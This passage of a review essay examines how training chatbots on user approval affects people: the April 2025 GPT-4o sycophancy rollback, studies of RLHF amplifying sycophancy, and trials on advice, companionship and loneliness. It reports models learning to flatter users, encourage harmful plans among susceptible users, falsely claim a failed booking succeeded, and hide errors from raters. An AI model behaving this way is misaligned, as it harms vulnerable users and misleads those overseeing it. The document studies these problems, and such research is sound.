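Here d measures the distance between the two averages at each step, and B is the total influence allowed. A second limit applies to each step separately. Suppose a person's politics would stay at 0 on a scale from −1 to +1 without the AI, and the AI is equally likely to push them to either extreme. The average is still 0, so the AI has used none of its allowance, even though it is certain to have radicalised the person. The definition of influence in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*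 avoids this problem by comparing all possible outcomes and their probabilities.

That flaw looks repairable, but choosing a baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline for some products and a human tutor for educational ones. They leave open how to choose between baselines, how to measure conflict and regret, and where to set the limits. They also accept that comparing people with how they would have developed on their own is inadequate when their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They say an AI may have to intervene in such cases to preserve someone's agency. So their framework can enforce a standard for legitimate influence, but someone must first decide which changes would make the person's life better.

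## Training chatbots on user approval

A chatbot's developer cannot observe whether its answers improve anyone's life, but can easily collect ratings from the people who read them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that gave such ratings more influence, then withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping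 sycophancy in check.

The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that it praised users as geniuses. One person jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and the model answered that the plan "has potential".

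The update did well on OpenAI's standard pre-launch evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The company also gave several candidate versions to small groups of users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it prolonged conversations and praised users too readily. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the user data.

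Approval and engagement were therefore both higher for the version that the company soon withdrew. The trial with users was a weak check on the new training signal because both measured much the same thing. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them, and they will then like the model.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. The company described that version as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was the March update, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called recent updates before HH too sycophantic as well. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

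OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later post-mortem, it promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user data looked good. Letting behaviour problems block a launch is the bigger change, because it allows a judgement about what is good for users to overrule their approval. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a system that maximises it may have an incentive to change what satisfies people.

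The episode does not show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Its staff supported that explanation when they told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the company has not published a comparison with and without the thumbs-up data.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

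In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost immediately. Some people found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to.

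OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025, 0.1% would be 800,000 people. The percentage may also understate demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The #keep4o campaign (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". Some users tried to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026).

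These people had used the model for months and still wanted it, so their approval was based on long experience. A measure of long-term satisfaction would probably have counted their attachment in GPT-4o's favour. Critics saw the same attachment as a symptom of harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though a list of cases cannot show how often the chatbot was the cause.

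The protests do not prove that users wanted sycophancy. OpenAI says they valued GPT-4o's warmth and its help with creative work, and a chatbot can be warm without endorsing a bad business plan. Campaigners also have the strongest feelings, so they may not be typical users. But their complaints mattered commercially. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

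### An earlier experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced more extreme behaviour in the laboratory the year before, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. They trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot until its ratings stopped improving. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs-up data because it learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of from comparisons.

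They tested four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful plan, such as taking drugs | Encourage the plan and sometimes advise on carrying it out |
| Booking | Avoiding any mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
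| Advice | A pleasant experience after the user tried something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks so that more users tried it |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before this training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Training Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, had similar effects. The conversations lasted only one or two steps, so a chatbot does not need a long-term plan to learn to exploit approval. Training on conversations of up to ten steps produced no significant increase in harm, but it was unstable.

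In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made most users prefer sound advice to flattery. A minority, whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Training on user approval can favour encouraging susceptible users even when they are a small minority. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate encouragement at 1 and sound advice at 0.4, while the rest rate encouragement at 0 and sound advice at 0.8. Giving everyone sound advice produces an average rating of 0.792, and encouraging everyone produces 0.02. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest sound advice produces 0.804, the highest possible average. The gain is tiny, but other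 users' ratings don't fall, so training still favours this approach as long as the chatbot can tell the groups apart.

The researchers tried two main remedies. They mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had another language model filter out harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage people from booking, which the filter was worse at detecting.

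The manipulative chatbots often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not change at all. Adding safety data improved some scores without fixing the behaviour in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on these tests could conclude that the problem had been fixed.

When Williams and colleagues had a chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches an answer, but the result is still a reason not to judge whether an assistant serves someone's welfare by the reasons it gives.

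The researchers simulated all the users and decided what would please them, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. The experiment therefore cannot show how many real people would reward a chatbot for supporting their drug use, or how fast a commercial product would change. It does show that a chatbot can learn through ordinary training to identify and exploit such people, if they exist and their messages distinguish them from other users. The GPT-4o episode later provided evidence that real users reward flattery, but not that the model had singled out vulnerable users.

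### How ratings can amplify agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user suggests a false belief, for instance by proposing a wrong answer to a factual question. The original model agrees in some of its possible answers and corrects the user in others. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training pushes toward high rewards, which is a different use of the symbol from the one in the Boltzmann model of human choice. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Then

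change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

E[e^(βr)] is the average weight across the original model's answers. Cov, the covariance, is positive if agreeing answers have a higher average weight than corrections. Training therefore increases sycophancy when agreeing answers are over-represented among the answers the reward model scores highly.

Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time.

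| Reward for agreeing | Reward for correcting | β | Share that agrees after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 65% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 8% |

With weak training, only the average rewards matter, but strong training gives more influence to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose corrections always score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is extremely flattering, scores 5. Agreeing answers then average only 0.5, and under weak training (β = 0.1) their share falls slightly, to 19%. Under strong training (β = 1) it rises to 59%, an increase that a developer who checked only average rewards would miss.

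The bias in the reward comes from the people who compare answers. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the reward model can fit these raters' choices, the bias depends on the average log-odds with which they prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. This average can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, as it would if they chose agreement 55% of the time in nine comparisons and correction 95% of the time in a tenth.

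Raters might prefer answers that agree with a user's mistake because agreement seems kind, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if sharing the mistake matters much, ratings will be more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up buttons. No one has tested this conjecture directly.

The researchers measured how common the bias is by generating 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each of a set of factual questions that included a false hint, then scoring them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of questions. The researchers also generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Increasing the number of answers made agreement more common on the questions where it had scored higher, and correction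 more common on the rest. Optimising for ratings can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) for agreeing answers and m₀ is the average for corrections. In the example where agreement earns 1, correction earns 0 and β is 1, the penalty is 1. Both kinds of answer then earn the same reward, and the share of agreeing answers stays at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the result of RLHF as little as possible while preventing any increase in agreement. A single penalty for all such prompts would be more practical, and earlier researchers found that a similar one reduced sycophancy.

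Shapira and colleagues have not tested their correction. It would not remove any sycophancy the original model had, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which a model might learn to evade during training. Someone must also know which beliefs are false, which is feasible for trivia but much harder when a user asks whether to leave their husband.

### Disagreement about where sycophancy comes from

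In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that ratings are the main cause. They examined three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then learns from example answers, and finally learns from preferences between answers. The researchers measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, sided with the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image when asked for personal advice. The table averages the three models' scores.

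| Type of sycophancy | After text prediction | After example answers | After preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before the models learned from preferences. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In OLMo 3, the biggest increase in siding with users' opinions came later, when the model trained on tasks with checkable answers. Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy. Example answers activated it about as strongly as preference data did, and the models had trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them. The researchers conclude that developers'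 choice of examples may be more to blame than human preferences.

Part of this conflict is only apparent. Shapira and colleagues' theory gives the conditions under which preference training increases sycophancy, and their measurements imply that sycophancy should decrease on most questions, which is compatible with an average effect near zero. The effect is also smaller when the original model already agrees most of the time. With the same rewards and β = 1, training raises the share of agreeing responses by 20 points if it starts at 20%, but by only 6 points if it starts at 90%.

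Disagreement remains about what developers should fix. A penalty during preference training would leave most of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found. However, leading chatbots that had learned from preferences wrote many of the example answers in their study, so the smaller models may have copied sycophancy that ratings had produced in those chatbots. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

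In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) question whether raters favour flattery in general, counting only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy. In three sets of human preference data, raters chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points among paid crowdworkers, 8.6 points among users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and 1.5 points in a sample of people in five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

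There were exceptions when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a mistaken view of who was at fault in a quarrel. Chatbot Arena voters then favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and the crowdworkers by 3.4, while raters in the five-country set slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters are the group most like people clicking a thumbs-up in ChatGPT. But the groups saw different conversations and instructions, so the comparison does not prove that people are worse judges of answers to their own questions.

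Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of agreement. Developers increasingly have language models rate answers against written criteria. When the researchers had a model write criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded answers that avoided correcting users' factual errors. The researchers also trained a small model on criteria for 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Inappropriate agreement was 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. Criteria for randomly selected values had mixed effects.

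Sycophancy can also come from information a model receives about the user after training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had no clear effect. Assistants that remember their users could therefore become more sycophantic without further training on ratings.

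None of these studies trained a model on live ratings from ChatGPT users, as OpenAI did. They give good reason to doubt that ratings explain all sycophancy, but are weak evidence about what happens when a company gives those ratings more weight.

### Whether a rating expresses a stable preference

Hibbard cited an experiment in which men defended a choice of photograph that they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, looked for it among people who rate chatbot answers. Fifty participants read pairs of answers and picked the better one in each. On a fifth of the trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it and asked them to explain why. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

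One participant chose a reply that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the "morning star". When the other reply, which confused Lucifer with the planet, was swapped in, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Other participants also missed the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had remembered something about it.

The 91% is not an error rate for ratings, because companies record the choice when the rater makes it, and Wu's swaps came afterwards, when participants could no longer compare the two answers. Participants were also judging unfamiliar text about other people's questions, and might have remembered advice about their own lives better. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that a rater's explanation confirms a considered preference. Participants also agreed with the existing labels for the same material only 56% of the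 time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, which is more direct evidence that ratings are unstable.

Wu then tested how much unreliable ratings matter by reversing some of them before training reward models. Reversing 10% reduced one model's accuracy by less than a percentage point. The gap between its scores for good and bad answers halved when about 16% of ratings were wrong, compared with 33% for a larger model. Errors in close comparisons did much more damage than errors in easy ones. With half the ratings reversed, the reward model was useless for choosing answers. The scores of the answers it chose still rose as it had more to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would see what looked like steady progress.

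Replacing people with language models does not solve this. Wu had language models choose between answers, then pressured them to change their choices. The median model did so 91% of the time.

### Raters who see only part of the work

A person with stable preferences can still approve of the wrong thing if they cannot see what the AI did. Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse this problem for RLHF in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, the rater sees only part of the AI's work, forms a belief about the rest and rates the result according to that belief. Standard training assumes that the rater saw everything, so it maximises how good the work looks to the rater.

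In one of their examples, an AI installs software and can hide error messages. As an illustration, the installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 6 and always visible. A failure is worth −1 if the error message is shown and −3 if it is hidden, because the user then does not know that anything needs fixing. Not trying is worth 0. When the log shows neither a success nor an error message, the rater assigns probability p to the AI having hidden a failure and 1 − p to it not having tried.

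| Policy | True average value | How it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.5 | 3 − 1.5p |
| Do not install | 0 | −3p |

Hiding errors looks best whenever p is below one third, so a trusting rater trains the AI to deceive them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the AI appears to perform better by making the rater overestimate its performance more.

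A suspicious rater causes a different problem. If the rater assumes that silence means the AI did nothing, the AI learns to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they worked hard, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that when events fully determine what the rater sees, any policy that is best by the ratings but not by true value must show at least one of these faults relative to a policy that is best by true value but not by the ratings.

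Training can account for what the rater did not see if the developer knows what the rater believes. In four small tests with simulated raters, this method produced the best policy three times, while standard training never did. In the fourth test, the ratings contained too little information to show that hiding errors was bad. Real raters' beliefs differ and are hard to measure, so the method is far from practical use.

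The booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment had the same opportunity as the software installer, since users could not see that the tool had failed. Advice about someone's life is even harder to judge, because a person who rates an answer at the end of a conversation does not yet know whether following it will lose them their job, and could not find out from a log.

### How often recent models are sycophantic

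Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular user. Without a user profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the bottom of the range. The newest models tested, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than today's leading ones. The rates also do not measure everyday sycophancy, because most messages are not designed to provoke it.

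Other tests give much higher figures because they count different behaviors. Yang and colleagues' final models scored between 74% and 87% for protecting users' self-image, but that test also counts emotional validation and indirect advice, which are sometimes appropriate. A developer could lower such a score by making a chatbot curt, without making it more honest.

In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, the average model agreed inappropriately with 14% of messages from users who seemed open to disagreement and 34% of messages from users who did not.

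## Trials comparing what chatbot users like with how they fare

To learn whether a chatbot's agreement harms its users, researchers have to record what people think of the chatbot and how they fare afterwards, not just how often it agrees with them. The best evidence comes from trials that randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to either use a chatbot or go without one. Surveys that compare users with non-users are harder to interpret, because people who are already lonely or troubled may be more likely to use a chatbot.

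### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and participants read a reply that either agreed with that verdict or took the person's side. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of replies that took the participant's side compared with critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

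| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, second version (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In all three experiments, people preferred the reply that made them less willing to mend the relationship. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

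In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, agreeing replies affected participants' judgement about equally whether they were told that a person or a machine had written the reply. Those told it was a person trusted the reply more and rated it more highly. A warm, chatty style made no difference to participants' judgement. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

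These experiments compare agreement with disapproval rather than with neutral advice. In the live chat reported in their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The critical model may therefore have pushed people toward apologising as much as the agreeing model pushed them away from it. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so a neutral comparison would be hard to create.

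The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live chats, and nobody had judged who was at fault. Some participants were presumably in the right, so apologising would not have been an improvement for them. The evidence of distorted judgement is stronger for the imagined disputes, which had an outside verdict. Apologising also benefits the other person, so it is an imperfect measure of the user's own welfare. The researchers measured intentions right after the conversation and did not track the friendships afterwards.

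### How Claude users rate risky conversations

Ratings from everyday use show a similar preference. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or take over personal decisions, for example by scripting a break-up message that the user sends unchanged. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed they were prophets or the targets of organised stalking.

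The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up than average.

Where there were signs that harm had already happened, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. They were still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted against their own values. Some of the latter had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A company that collected ratings after people had seen the results might therefore detect bad messages. It would not detect false beliefs that people still held, just as Bob, once converted, would go on approving of conspiracy theories.

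The low ratings partly result from the method, because the classifiers used expressions of regret to identify many of these cases. The study is also observational, so it cannot show how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer, and people who rate answers may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it doesn't simply reflect higher ratings for personal conversations. They also accept that some people may really want to hand over decisions. Asking for a complete script can be sensible if the user is writing to a landlord in a second language.

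### Following advice without feeling better

People often act on what a chatbot tells them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions, 59.5% said the same. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

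Discussing a problem did not leave people better off than discussing a hobby. The study's well-being score combined several mood and health questionnaires. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups' scores had changed by 0.09 less than the hobby group's. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Between 6% and 8% of participants developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between the groups.

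Giving the chatbot personal information about the user had a small benefit. It raised the share of users who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and improved well-being at follow-up by 0.05. But even people who received personalised advice did no better than the hobby group.

People who followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who did not, and their well-being improved more. The same was true of people who followed suggestions about hobbies. Someone ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is. A company that surveyed only its advice users would have missed the hobby comparison and could easily have concluded that the advice worked.

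The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether either conversation was better than none. Three weeks is too short to judge advice about changing careers. The participants also had more protection than ordinary users, because a filter replaced potentially harmful replies that would otherwise have reached 22 of them.

People may also overstate how much advice affects them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants made a donation decision with real stakes after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also as more sycophantic. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. *Tailored to you* (2026) also cites an experiment in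 which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified. These decisions were very different from the health and career problems in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, so the results are compatible, but they show that high ratings for an adviser do not guarantee that it will influence anyone.

### Liking a companion less and missing it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of how people's feelings about a chatbot change with use. The researchers had 2,028 UK adults talk to one for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The versions ranged from a cold, formal chatbot to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried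 to build a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned both the version and the topic of conversation, which was either personal and emotional matters or UK politics.

The trial tested whether "wanting" and "liking", which Berridge separated in rats, could also diverge in chatbot users. After each session, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Each week they reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, the main measure of wanting. The table shows how much higher the relationship-seeking versions scored than the relationship-avoiding ones, on 100-point scales.

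| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People rated the friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than the formal ones in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth, as they grew slightly tired of the friendly versions and slowly warmed to the formal ones. Sadness at the end of conversations increased in all groups, and faster with the friendly versions, even though people felt less and less understood. A company that relied on first impressions would overestimate how much people would enjoy a friendly chatbot a month later. Long-term ratings would reduce this error but still favour the friendly versions.

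Neither emotional health nor social health improved. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health was 0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so a large benefit or harm over four weeks is unlikely. People's mood was slightly better just after talking to a friendly version, but the effect faded over the month. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06 SD). A comparison with another 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that talking about politics helped a little and talking about emotions made no difference. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

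For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, but a quarter would show this combination by chance if the two trends were unrelated and each was equally likely to rise or fall. In the more informative randomised comparison, about one more person developed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendly version instead of a formal one. The figure was one more for every 11 when friendly versions discussing emotions were compared with formal ones discussing politics.

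Sadness at the end of a conversation is also a loose measure of "wanting" in Berridge's sense. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose something that is good for them. In a behavioural test, 44% spent extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, but friendly versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than formal ones. Most participants seem to have spent time on something that did little for them, whereas people with severe addictions continue despite harm. Kirk and colleagues do not describe the typical result as addiction.

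Moderately friendly versions had the strongest effects, and extreme friendliness put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to the level of friendliness that produced the most attachment.

### Chatbots as company for lonely people

In Kirk and colleagues' initial survey, a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Trials have produced conflicting results on whether such use makes people less lonely.

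In the largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group continued as usual. The 12,365 participants were split about equally between the groups, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The daily conversations increased loneliness and symptoms of depression and reduced life satisfaction. People in the conversation group also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated their conversations with AI as more pleasant than the control group did.

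This is the clearest example of people enjoying conversations that left them worse off. But the trial tested the effect of asking people to talk to an AI every day, which many of them would not otherwise have done. Someone who turns to a chatbot only after a bad day might benefit. The instruction may also have caused some of the harm by prompting people to dwell on their problems. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may in some cases reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. A comparison group that wrote in a diary every day would have helped separate these explanations.

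A smaller trial did include such a group. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues studied 296 first-semester university students, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. For two weeks, each student texted a supportive chatbot, texted another student or wrote a short journal entry. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that those who texted another student became less lonely, while those who texted the chatbot did not. Both groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day, so the amount of conversation does not explain the difference.

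Other researchers, including De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, have concluded that companion chatbots can help. Osmonbekov also describes a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, although the decline could have had other causes. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues accept that brief conversations provide immediate benefits, and a chatbot could relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over several weeks. The effect probably also depends on what other company is available. A chatbot may take up time that a new student could spend making friends, whereas an older person who lives alone and rarely has visitors may lose very little by using one.

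Long-term studies follow people for longer than trials do but do not assign them at random. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict later change, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

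*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. People who kept using chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, and less contact with other people statistically accounted for the link. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey, about a year after the first. The researchers adjusted for the dropouts, but they could not fully determine how the other 63% were doing.

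### Two weeks without an assistant

Most people use chatbots for practical tasks, and even this use may affect their social lives. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

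| Outcome | Effect of fourteen days without AI, compared with one day |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 SD |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 SD |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 SD |
| Emotional state and general well-being | No significant change |
| Daily time spent working | No significant change |

An effect of 0.10 SD is small. It is close to the 0.09 SD improvement in well-being that Allcott and colleagues found after four weeks without Facebook, although the two studies measured different things.

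When asked how their social lives had changed, 42% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks described an improvement and another 42% described little or no change. About 8% mentioned turning to other people for help or conversation they would usually have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues. Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but how long they used it each day made no difference.

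If this explanation is right, an assistant can make someone lonelier without flattering them or giving bad answers. A user who gets a good recipe in ten seconds has good reason to give it a thumbs-up. The rating accurately reflects the quality of the recipe, but not the loss of the phone call to a parent that the user would otherwise have made.

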